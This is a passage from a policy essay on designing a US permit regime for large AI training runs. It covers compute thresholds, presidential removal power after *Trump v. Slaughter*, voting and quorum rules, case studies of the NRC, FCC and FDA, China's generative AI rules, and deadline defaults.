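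A fixed timetable at least stops the secretary from choosing when to review the threshold. It also makes reviews more likely. A survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, found that agencies reviewed their rules more often when they had a clear interval for doing so. Congress could also require the secretary to publish the evidence for each change and delay it by a year, so that the change was less likely to be tailored to a run already planned. These safeguards would make the threshold slower to change. The law-journal article suggests that Congress could authorise rules that take effect before the public comments on them. That would help if a new technique suddenly made smaller models dangerous, but a company unfairly targeted by such a rule could object only after it took effect.

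S. 2938 would make a quick change to the threshold almost impossible, because any new definition the Energy Secretary proposed would need a joint resolution of Congress. Both chambers would have to pass the resolution, and the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override a veto. The bill provides no way around the Senate filibuster, so 41 senators could keep the old threshold in place. This process makes it hard to change the threshold as a favour to one company. Blocking a change is much easier, because a company that benefits from the existing threshold needs only those 41 senators or a secretary who never sends a proposal.

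An obsolete threshold may cover dozens of models that nobody worries about any more and miss a more efficient, more dangerous one. If the testing programme could not test every covered model properly, its staff would have to choose which to test thoroughly, and so would gain the discretion that Congress had withheld from the secretary. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would force some review. But by then the largest training runs would be 128 times larger even if they only doubled each year, and at least 16,000 times larger if they kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as they have over the past decade.

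The European rule falls between these two. The AI Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national governments objects within a set period. Inaction by the other institutions therefore lets a change through, whereas under S. 2938 it would block the change. A court can also check whether a change meets the AI Act's legal test. A government with a promising AI company could still press the Commission to raise the threshold above that company's next model, and opponents would then have to assemble a majority to stop it. Congress could not copy this procedure exactly, because under the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) it cannot give one chamber the power to cancel an agency's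 rule.

A formula could move the threshold without anyone having to decide on a new one. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, and estimate that it would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But one company could change the rules for its competitors. Suppose the record is 2 × 10^26, which puts the threshold at 2 × 10^25. If somebody trains a model with 3 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26, and a rival could repeat the old record run without a permit. Such a rule makes sense if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but not if models of the old record size are dangerous in themselves.

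Another suggestion is to adjust the measure of compute for better algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. There is no agreed way to calculate this "effective compute", so the official who chose the method would in practice set the threshold.

### When compute stops tracking ability

All these rules assume that more training compute roughly means a more capable model. Caputo, writing in early 2025, argued that this was becoming less true of pretraining. The largest new runs had reportedly disappointed leading companies, and some researchers thought that good training text was running out. Progress was coming instead from reasoning models, which do a lot of computation while working on an answer. If that continued, he expected that many more companies would reach the frontier and that regulators could no longer rely on watching a few well-known developers.

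Caputo relied partly on press reports and acknowledged that experts disagreed. His argument most weakens the case for a threshold that counts only pretraining. He thought the EU's reference to "cumulative" compute would have to be read quite broadly to cover the new methods, but the EU's list of activities before deployment already seems broad enough to include reinforcement learning. The list does not cover the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. A training threshold cannot capture that compute, and a permit system that relied on compute alone would miss some of the models it was meant to catch.

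Like the law-journal article, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* would use training compute only as a first filter. In addition to its compute threshold, the EU lets the Commission designate a model based on its size, test results or reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to models below the threshold. This makes it harder for a dangerous model to go unregulated, but it also lets officials pick the criterion that catches a particular company. The final version of SB 1047 required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. Requiring both gives officials less discretion but misses models that cost less to train.

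A threshold could also depend on how much a developer spends on AI in a year. Auditors already examine company accounts, and a developer's status would change less often than the size of its training runs. The California report warns against general measures of company size, because some important AI developers have few employees, while a large firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. A measure limited to AI spending would avoid most of this problem. It could still miss an inexpensive but dangerous model, and officials would have to decide how to treat joint ventures and discounted computing.

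Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring danger, but officials would have to decide which tests to trust, and a developer cannot test a model before training begins. Results from an earlier model could justify closer scrutiny of its successor. A developer planning its first large run would have no such results, so the regulator would have to use compute or spending to decide whether the run needed a permit.

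## Who decides and who can dismiss them

The Sanders and Casar bill would let one cabinet secretary, whom the president can fire at any time, decide whether a planned training run above the threshold may start. Congress has often given sensitive decisions to commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, but it can no longer protect most agencies this way. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices held that the president may fire the members of one such commission at will, and their reasoning would almost certainly cover a body that issued training permits.

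### What each protection was meant to stop

The commission in that case was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Congress created it in 1914 with a design that many later agencies copied. Its five members serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The statute let the president remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

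If several members decide, a politician who wants a favour has to win over a majority instead of one person. Staggered terms stop a new president from replacing everyone at once. The Federal Reserve has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). If they all served full terms, a seat would open every two years, so a president would fill only two of the seven in a four-year term.

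Party balance puts likely critics inside the agency. Members from the minority party usually lose the important votes, but they see the staff's advice and can publish a dissent if their colleagues approve a weak application from one of the president's donors. They will be less willing to dissent if the president can fire them for it, so removal protection is very important to the rest of the design.

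Independent funding guards against a congressional committee or budget office that threatens to cut an agency's money to get its way, but the agency's own head can still turn the money down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of through annual requests to Congress. In February 2025 its new acting director, whom President Trump had just installed, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment. An AI regulator could be funded by fees from developers, but with only five to ten large developers paying, it might hesitate to upset any of them.

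None of these protections keeps out an official who already sides with the industry, and a law that protects an honest expert from the president protects that official equally well. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority in *Slaughter*, gives William Humphrey as an example of such an official. When Humphrey joined the FTC in 1925, he had close ties to lumber companies that had received bad publicity from an FTC investigation.

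### The arithmetic of several signatures

Suppose three officials vote on a training permit, and political pressure bends each of them with probability 0.2, independently of the others. An official who does not bend votes correctly. If all three must sign, a bad application gets through only when all three bend:

0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%

A good application fails if even one of them bends:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or 48.8%

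If two votes out of three are enough, each error has the same probability:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%

| Who must agree | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 20% | 20% |
| All three of three | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26.3% |

A majority vote reduces both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, and a larger commission reduces them further. Requiring all three members of a commission to sign nearly eliminates wrongful approvals, but makes it more than twice as easy to block a political opponent as with a single official.

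The 0.2 figure is arbitrary, but its exact value matters less than whether the votes are independent. If one person can dismiss all three officials, and they bend only when that person pressures them together, they bend in the same cases, and both errors return to 20% under every rule in the table. Partial control has much of the same effect. Suppose each official still bends in 20% of cases, but three quarters of those result from a president pressuring all three at once. A majority vote then produces each error about 15.8% of the time. With three signatures, wrongful approvals rise from 0.8% to 15%.

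### Trump v. Slaughter

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic and two Republican members. The Democratic chair soon resigned, as is customary, and in March Trump fired the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglect or malfeasance.

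Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts because of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision about the same clause in the same statute. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired FTC commissioner William Humphrey over politics, and the justices unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. They reasoned that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than an exercise of the president's executive power, so Congress could protect its members from dismissal. Congress relied on that decision to create dozens of similar commissions.

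Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court's majority, found that later cases had left almost nothing of *Humphrey's Executor* and overruled what remained. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who needs subordinates to use it. Roberts argued that if the president cannot fire them, he cannot be responsible for what they do. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them for large penalties.

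The majority's main practical argument is that voters can punish a president for what his officials do but cannot punish a commissioner. Roberts relies on Alexander Hamilton's warning that when several people share executive power, they can hide their mistakes and blame each other. He also does not accept that commissions are above politics. An agency that need not fear the president may instead do what powerful members of Congress want. A commission on AI permits could have this weakness, since a senator who controls its budget may also want a developer's data centre in her state.

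This argument works better for general policy than for individual permits. Voters are very unlikely to replace a president because officials delayed one company's application for four months, even if they hear about it, and a second-term president cannot run again.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, agreed that accountability is valuable but said that stability and impartiality are constitutional values too. She argued that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had balanced these aims for over a century, and that judges should have left the balance to them. In her view, the protections kept agencies from punishing a president's enemies or doing favours for his friends. She also pointed out that other safeguards depend on removal protection. Without it, a president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing everyone from the other party, and can end a seven-year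 term at any time. By the time of the decision, the FTC had two members left, both Republicans.

Sotomayor argued that presidents had always had some influence over protected commissioners. The president usually chose the chair and helped shape the budget, and the FTC's priorities changed noticeably from one administration to the next. On this view, the old system let elections change policy while making it harder to interfere in a particular case, which is roughly what a permit body needs.

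Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about how much power it gives the president. He wrote that a company that has lost favour might survive an investigation by one agency, but perhaps not a series of actions by several agencies that all answer to the White House. One of his examples is the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters. In 2025 its chairman objected to a late-night host's remarks and suggested that broadcasters could act "the easy way or the hard way". An AI developer that needed training permits, export licences and federal contracts would be in a similar position.

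Gorsuch would have Congress write more of the rules itself and courts decide more of the disputes. He also warned that Congress can hand over power by a simple majority but may need a veto-proof majority to take it back. This is a good reason to give any permit law an expiry date, because a president who wanted to keep the power would then need a new vote in Congress.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

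On the same day, the justices voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, stay in office while she contests her removal. Trump had tried to fire Cook, whose term runs until 2038, in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud. She denies them, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026).

The ruling is fairly narrow on the facts. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the president had to tell Cook of the charges and let her answer them, though perhaps only in writing. Courts can review whether his cause is sufficient, which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to her duties. They have not yet decided whether the allegations against Cook meet that standard.

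Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, justified the different treatment on historical grounds. The First and Second Banks of the United States influenced the money supply in the early republic without being under the president's full control, and he regarded the Federal Reserve as their successor. He added that the founders knew how much harm even a suspicion of political interference with money could do.

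An AI permit body could similarly argue that if people suspected the White House of choosing who received permits, foreign governments and the public would stop treating a permit as evidence that a company's safety plan was adequate. But the exception rests on history as well as policy, and there is no obvious founding-era body that licensed a dangerous technology outside the president's control. A lawyer might cite an 1838 statute under which federal judges appointed steamboat boiler inspectors, but it came half a century after the Constitution and does not show that the inspectors were protected from the president. The permit body would probably need the votes of the three *Slaughter* dissenters and two justices from the majority to win.

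Congress could try to use the exception by having the Federal Reserve issue the permits. Sotomayor asked in her dissent what happens if Congress gives the central bank new functions that the early banks never had, and nobody knows the answer. The plan would endanger the independence of monetary policy and give decisions about AI safety to economists.

### Bodies without executive power

The Supreme Court also left room for Congress to protect from dismissal the members of a body that exercises no executive power. A permit authority would not qualify. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, and refusing a company permission to train a model clearly does that.

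Members of a body that only investigated and reported might qualify for protection from dismissal. Roberts cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue people from the power to gather information for Congress. Congress could therefore probably create an independent AI testing commission, protect its members from dismissal, and have it publish an assessment of each application. A presidential appointee would still grant or refuse the permit. If the appointee approved an ally's training run after the commission had found the security plan inadequate, or refused a critic's after it had found no fault, the public could see the discrepancy.

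The commission would need information that developers may not want to share. If it could fine a company for withholding test results, it would be enforcing the law against a private party, and its members might lose their protection from dismissal. Congress could make the secretary enforce the commission's requests, but the secretary could decline to enforce them against a friend. It may be better to require the commission's completed report with every application, so that a developer who refuses to cooperate cannot get a permit.

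Lower-ranking officials might also keep some protection. The justices did not decide whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers", who work under a superior appointed by the president, so Congress might be able to protect the head of a permit office's review staff. The superior would need the power to overrule that person's decisions, and the president could fire the superior, but a protected reviewer could still put an honest assessment in the file for a court or a later Congress to find. Ordinary staff are becoming easier to fire. Gorsuch noted a 2026 rule that puts tens of thousands more federal positions in a category without the usual civil-service protection. The majority also left open the status of judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court, so Congress might assign some AI decisions to such judges.

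### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the closest American equivalent of a training-permit body, because nobody may build or operate a commercial reactor without its approval. Congress created it in 1974, partly because the previous agency had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Its statute has the same removal clause as the FTC's. The *Slaughter* decision concerned only the FTC, but Sotomayor listed the NRC among the agencies that will probably lose their independence.

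The White House had begun to take control of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) well before the ruling. Executive Order 14215 of February 2025 required independent agencies to submit significant draft rules for White House review and to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. In May, Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations and reconsider how it estimates the harm from low doses of radiation. The order's aim was to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050.

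These orders treated reactor developers alike, and politicians in both parties had long complained that licensing was too slow. In 2024 Congress had directed the NRC, through the ADVANCE Act, to work more efficiently. A president who presses an agency to act faster for every applicant is mostly making policy, though possibly at the expense of safety.

On June 13, 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the NRC under President Biden and whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said the president had acted without cause and contrary to existing law. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations are more effective when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". That is reasonable to expect of a cabinet, but a safety commissioner sometimes has to vote against a reactor the president wants built. In September Bradley Crowell, one of the two remaining Democrats, told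 a Senate committee that the administration could fire him any day for reasons unknown.

The NRC has since approved several important projects. In July 2025 it cleared the Palisades plant in Michigan, which had closed in 2022, to return to operating status. In December its staff finished the safety review of a new type of reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, taking 18 months instead of the planned 27. The commission authorised construction in March 2026.

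None of this proves that politics corrupted a decision. The NRC had approved a NuScale reactor design ahead of schedule in May 2025, before Hanson's dismissal, and the Biden administration had supported the Palisades restart with a large loan. TerraPower's founder, Bill Gates, reportedly gave about $50 million to a group supporting Kamala Harris in 2024, so the company's permit doesn't look like a reward for loyalty to Trump. If political pressure affected these reviews, it probably favoured the nuclear industry as a whole. A president who thought the country was losing an AI race to China would have a similar reason to rush every training permit.

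Outsiders also cannot tell whether a commissioner had doubts about a reactor and kept quiet. After a president dismisses one commissioner, the others know he can dismiss them too, and he may never need to do it again.

### Empty seats and voting rules

A president can also disable a commission by leaving it with too few members to vote. The NRC needs three members for a quorum. After Hanson's dismissal and the resignation of a Republican commissioner that summer, it had only three until the Senate began filling the vacancies in December 2025, so one more departure would have stopped its votes on licences.

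The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate gas pipelines, lost its quorum in 2017. Trump replaced its chairman, Norman Bay, who then resigned and left the five-seat commission with two members. The commissioners rushed to approve several large pipelines in Bay's last days, but other major projects waited about six months for a new quorum. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had no quorum for more than five years from January 2017 and accumulated thousands of undecided cases.

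An AI permit body that lost its quorum could not approve any applications unless the law said otherwise. That would favour developers whose runs already had permits. It would be a crude way to hurt a critic, since the president's allies would have to wait too. But a president or a Senate majority that wanted to stop all large training runs could do so by denying the body a quorum, without passing a law.

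Congress can still set quorums and voting rules after *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the justices have never questioned Congress's power to prescribe general procedures for agencies. It suggests that Congress could require a supermajority, so that a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other would need at least one vote from the minority party to act. By the arithmetic above, requiring four of five votes would make wrongful approvals rare if the members voted independently, but about a quarter of good applications would fail.

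The president could respond by firing the two minority members. But if the law required four votes regardless of vacancies, the commission could not approve anything, including an application from the president's friend. This would give a president who wants permits for his allies a reason to keep his critics on the commission. It would not restrain a president who wants to block everyone, and it would also let two commissioners block every application. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that such rules may make an agency slow or unable to act.

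Congress could also require the president to give reasons before dismissing a commissioner, but such a rule may be hard to enforce. A president must already give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without that notice. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

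### Legal independence in practice

European countries gave many regulators legal independence from the 1980s onwards, and political scientists have studied whether it made any difference. In a 2002 article, Fabrizio Gilardi devised an index that scores each regulator's formal independence from 0 to 1. It covers the terms on which the head and board serve, the agency's obligations to government and parliament, its control of its money and staff, and its powers. The index is based on what the law provides, so a regulator could score highly even if a minister regularly pressured its director in private.

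In 2007, Martino Maggetti compared the law with practice at a small group of Western European regulators and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), by Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop, found that regulators with stronger legal protection also tended to be more independent in practice. These results are compatible, because legal protection can make independence more likely without guaranteeing it. Part of the association may reflect national habits, since politicians who respect regulators are more willing to protect them by law.

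Politicians can respond to legal protection by choosing regulators more carefully. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined about 700 senior appointments to Western European regulators and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job when the agency had more legal independence. A minister who cannot easily dismiss a regulator has more reason to appoint an ally. Protection from dismissal therefore needs to come with rules on appointment, such as required technical experience or confirmation by a broad majority in the legislature.

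A government can remove a regulator through informal pressure alone. In January 2025 the British government pushed out Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), less than halfway through his term. Ministers wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, said he had recognised it was time to make way for somebody who shared the government's strategic direction. His interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had previously run Amazon's British business.

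In March the CMA decided that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under the merger rules, because Microsoft had not gained control of the company. Some campaigners blamed government pressure. That is possible, but the CMA had also declined to open full investigations into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024, when Bokkerink was still chair. The CMA publishes its reasons, so outsiders can compare these decisions and judge whether it treated Microsoft differently.

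## Criteria, deadlines and court review

A permit law must also specify what an applicant has to prove, how long officials may take to decide, and what a judge can do about a bad decision. These rules matter more now that the president can probably dismiss the head of the permit body. Suppose a developer whose chief executive has publicly criticised the president applies to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Officials who want to hurt the company will have several opportunities to do so between its application and the end of its appeal.

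Delays can start before anyone reads the safety plan. A review period usually begins only when the agency accepts an application as complete, so officials can postpone it by asking for one more document. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medicines in the United States, has 60 days to turn away an incomplete application for a new drug. An AI permit law could set a similar but shorter deadline, require a published list of documents, and treat an application as complete if officials have not identified anything missing by then.

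### Checklists and their limits

Once the review begins, officials' discretion depends mostly on the criteria. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) suggests conditions that would fit on a checklist, such as secure facilities, controls on access to the model's weights, safeguards against insiders, and tests at regular intervals during training. An inspector can verify most of these. If the agency denies a developer a permit because of poor security, the developer can show a judge that it has the same controls as a rival that received one.

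A checklist for whether the model will be safe is much harder to write, because developers may discover what it can do only after releasing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that there is little agreement about how to measure dangerous properties, or about which ones would be alarming. They also expect such properties to emerge during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to judge. They are discussing which developers a law should cover, but their argument applies equally to the conditions for a permit. A model could pass every test on a list written in 2026 and still be dangerous in a way nobody had thought of.

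If Congress told the agency to grant permits that serve "the public interest", an official could refuse a training run because of a danger that researchers had only just discovered. But the official could also refuse it because the company had laid off workers or because its chatbot had mocked the president, and a judge could not easily rule those reasons irrelevant.

As a reasonable compromise, the statute could list the harms that count and let the agency choose the tests, provided it publishes them before applications arrive. If a new technique made another test necessary, officials could add it by explaining why in writing and applying it to every later applicant. This would slow them down somewhat, and Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator.

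### Broadcasting and the public interest

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has worked under a broad standard since 1934. It may grant or transfer a broadcast licence only if doing so serves "the public interest, convenience, and necessity".

In July 2025 the FCC approved an $8 billion takeover of Paramount, the owner of CBS, by the film company Skydance. The deal needed FCC approval because it transferred broadcast licences. According to the FCC's announcement (2025), Skydance committed to "viewpoint diversity" at CBS. The company also agreed to end Paramount's diversity programmes and to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias at CBS News, according to TheWrap, an entertainment news site. Bloomberg Law's *Paramount, Skydance Win Merger Approval, Set Aug. 7 Closing Date* (2025) describes these as concessions that the Trump administration extracted.

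About three weeks before the approval, Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's private lawsuit over how CBS edited an interview with Kamala Harris. Paramount said the settlement had nothing to do with the merger. But Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, had said in late 2024 that a complaint about the same interview would probably come up when the FCC reviewed the deal.

The vague standard made this much easier. The FCC has long treated a variety of viewpoints as part of the public interest, so Carr could present an ombudsman for CBS News as an ordinary condition. Under a statute limited to matters such as signal interference and ownership, he would have had no grounds to ask for one. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, voted against the deal and accused Paramount of "cowardly capitulation", as Fortune (2025) reported. Her dissent made her objections public, but Skydance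 had no reason to appeal because it had its approval.

Companies that need an approval may try to please officials without being asked. In September 2025 Carr threatened broadcasters over remarks by the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel. Within hours Nexstar, which owns many local ABC affiliates and needed the FCC's approval to buy a rival, Tegna, said it would stop showing Kimmel's programme. Nexstar said it had not spoken to the FCC before deciding. That may well be true, since a company with a pending application can work out for itself what the chairman would like. An AI developer waiting for a permit might similarly adjust how its model answers questions about the president.

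### Political criteria in China

Precise criteria can also be political, as China's rules for generative AI show. The interim measures in force since August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image. A company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the government. The rules do not cover training, or models that a company does not offer to the public.

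A technical standard from February 2024 set numerical thresholds for these criteria. Companies had to assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample from a separate list of forbidden questions. It could refuse no more than 5% of another sample, which included acceptable questions about China's political system and history, so a company could not pass by making its model refuse everything political.

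By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services. The numerical criteria still left officials some discretion, because someone has to judge whether a model's answer is acceptable. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model failed its first review for unclear reasons. The company asked its competitors for advice, made adjustments and passed after several months.

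Clear criteria protect applicants from officials who stray from the law, but not from legislators who write political tests into it. In China, for example, an official who refuses to register a chatbot because it criticises the Communist Party is applying the law, which makes such criticism relevant to registration.

### Refusing a permit because of a model's views

In the United States, the First Amendment would probably stop Congress from copying China's criteria. It also limits what officials may do under neutral criteria. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who had regulated insurers in New York, told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in pursuing their other infractions if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment.

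An official may criticise a company's views and try to persuade it to change them, but may not do anything that the company could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat to use government power to punish or suppress speech. Some of the insurance in Vullo's case really was illegal, but that did not help her. An AI developer with a real gap in its security plan could therefore still have a good case if an official offered to overlook the gap in return for a friendlier chatbot.

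The developer's case is strongest if officials punish it for what its chief executive said, because that is plainly speech. It is less clear whether a model's answers count as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Other judges may disagree, since people choose the training data and decide how the model should behave. The government also has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. An executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality, but it does not stop anyone from training or selling other models.

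If judges treated a model's release as speech, a release permit would face further requirements. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court required the board to act within a short deadline and to prove that a film was unlawful, and it required a quick court decision. Those would be good rules for an AI permit even if the Constitution does not require them.

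The FCC's dispute with ABC shows how a free-speech claim can stop a licensing agency. In April 2026 the FCC ordered the eight stations ABC owns to apply for licence renewals that were not due until 2028 at the earliest. The order came a day after Trump attacked a Jimmy Kimmel sketch about Melania Trump. The FCC said the review grew out of an investigation of diversity policies at Disney, ABC's owner. On November 25 a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked the early review because Disney would probably be able to prove retaliation. Freedom Bunker's *Biden Judge Freezes Carr’s War On ABC* (2026), a post on a partisan site that quotes the opinion at length, reports that AliKhan cited a comment FCC chairman Brendan Carr made after the order: "If you didn't take us seriously, now you should." She also saw signs of a pretext in the FCC's use of early review, which it had not used for over half a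 century.

Much of the evidence AliKhan relied on came from public statements by Trump and Carr, so Disney would have had a weaker case against a more discreet chairman. Holmes's *Judge Deals Blow to FCC's Push for Early Renewal* reports that AliKhan also declined to forbid informal threats in general, because Disney's proposed wording was too vague.

Carr says he will appeal (TV Technology, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review*). He had insisted in October that the FCC had made no decision about the licences and that Disney was suing too early and in the wrong court (Hearn, 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*). If higher courts agree with him, a company may have to lose its licence before it can challenge a threat to take it away. ABC's lawyer compared this to waiting with one's "head on a guillotine" (CBS News,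 2026, *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*). ABC had already changed its programmes. Candidates for office stopped appearing on its talk show *The View*, and Kimmel released an interview with a Texas Democrat on YouTube instead of broadcasting it.

### What a delay costs

Officials who want to avoid a court case can simply take their time. Assume that an AI chip costs $2 an hour and that the developer has 100,000 of them waiting:

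100,000 × $2 × 24 = $4.8 million a day

$4.8 million × 90 = $432 million over 90 days

If each chip can do 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would take this cluster about 87 days. A 90-day delay would therefore roughly double the cost of the computing. The developer could reduce the loss by using the chips for smaller runs or to serve customers, but it could lose far more than $432 million if a rival released a better model during the delay.

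Officials lose nothing by waiting, but ten days of delay would cost the developer about $50 million. If someone hints that contributing that amount to a favoured project would help the application, paying would be cheaper than holding out, even if the developer were certain to get the permit eventually.

### If officials miss the deadline

A deadline helps only if missing it has a consequence. The FCC has an informal target of 180 days for reviewing mergers, but a company gets nothing if the review takes longer. A permit law can instead provide that an application is automatically approved, or automatically refused, if officials don't decide in time. Officials can then let the deadline pass to help a company they favour under the first rule, or to block one they dislike under the second, without signing a decision.

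| What the official wants | If silence means approval | If silence means refusal |
|---|---|---|
| To help an ally | Do nothing | Sign an approval |
| To hurt a critic | Sign a refusal and give reasons | Do nothing |

The FDA uses both rules. A company that wants to test a new drug on people may begin 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". The regulations limit the grounds for a hold to a list that includes unreasonable risk to the volunteers and unqualified investigators, and the FDA must explain the hold in writing within 30 days of ordering it. To sell the drug, the company must wait for the FDA's approval, however long that takes.

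This division makes sense for medicines, because an early trial exposes few people and the FDA can stop it later. A regulator can also stop an AI training run, but it cannot recover a stolen model. Default approval would also let a president who wanted no regulation cut the agency's staff until it missed every deadline. Under default refusal, a president who wanted no large training runs could block them all with the same cuts.

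Default approval can also escape court review. In December 2004 the telephone company Verizon asked the FCC to exempt some of its business services from regulation, under a law that grants such requests automatically if the FCC does not deny them in time. The commissioners split two to two, so the request was granted when the deadline passed in March 2006. Competitors sued, but a federal appeals court ruled in *Sprint Nextel v. FCC* (2007) that the FCC had taken no action for judges to review. Congress dealt with a similar gap in electricity regulation in 2018. If energy commissioners deadlock over a rate change, courts can now review the result as if it were an order, and each commissioner must give written reasons.

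Neither approval nor refusal is a very good default for the largest runs when the agency misses its deadline. Congress could instead require the review staff to publish a recommendation before the deadline, and let the recommendation take effect if the head of the agency did nothing. The head could still overrule the staff, but would have to sign and explain the decision. This would increase the pressure on the staff, and would work only if they finished on time.

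### Deadlines and safety at the FDA

Deadlines may also push officials into unsafe approvals. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return promises to decide on most applications within a set time. By the 2000s the FDA aimed to decide on 90% of standard applications within 10 months. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

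In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that about 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later received a severe warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but said that many were missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 5% of the 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few corrections can change the result considerably.

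Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues continued the dispute in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), which found that deadlines caused decisions to pile up just before the due date. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the link between these last-minute approvals and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant once they used clean data and allowed for other plausible causes. Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had also written to the journal in 2008, was defending his own agency, though that does not make him wrong. Reviewers may also take longest over drugs whose safety is doubtful, in which case drugs approved just before a deadline would have more safety problems even if deadlines did no harm.

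It seems fairly clear that decisions bunch up around deadlines, but uncertain whether deadlines make those decisions worse. An AI permit law could allow one fixed-length extension, with published reasons, when an application raises a new problem. Without that extension, officials who had not finished their review would have to choose between approving a training run they did not understand and refusing one that might be safe.

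An agency can also favour a company by reviewing its application faster. In June 2025 the FDA announced "national priority vouchers", which promise some companies a decision within one or two months. The qualifying priorities include making medicines in the United States and lowering their prices. On November 6 the White House announced price cuts by Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, and the FDA gave vouchers to weight-loss drugs from both companies on the same day. The FDA says its safety standards remain the same. But price is not a criterion for approving a drug, and a company that gives the president a popular announcement now has a chance of a faster review. When Congress created an older kind of voucher in 2007, it specified in the statute who qualifies. An AI permit body should review applications in the order it receives them unless the law creates a faster queue.

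### Reasons, records and contacts

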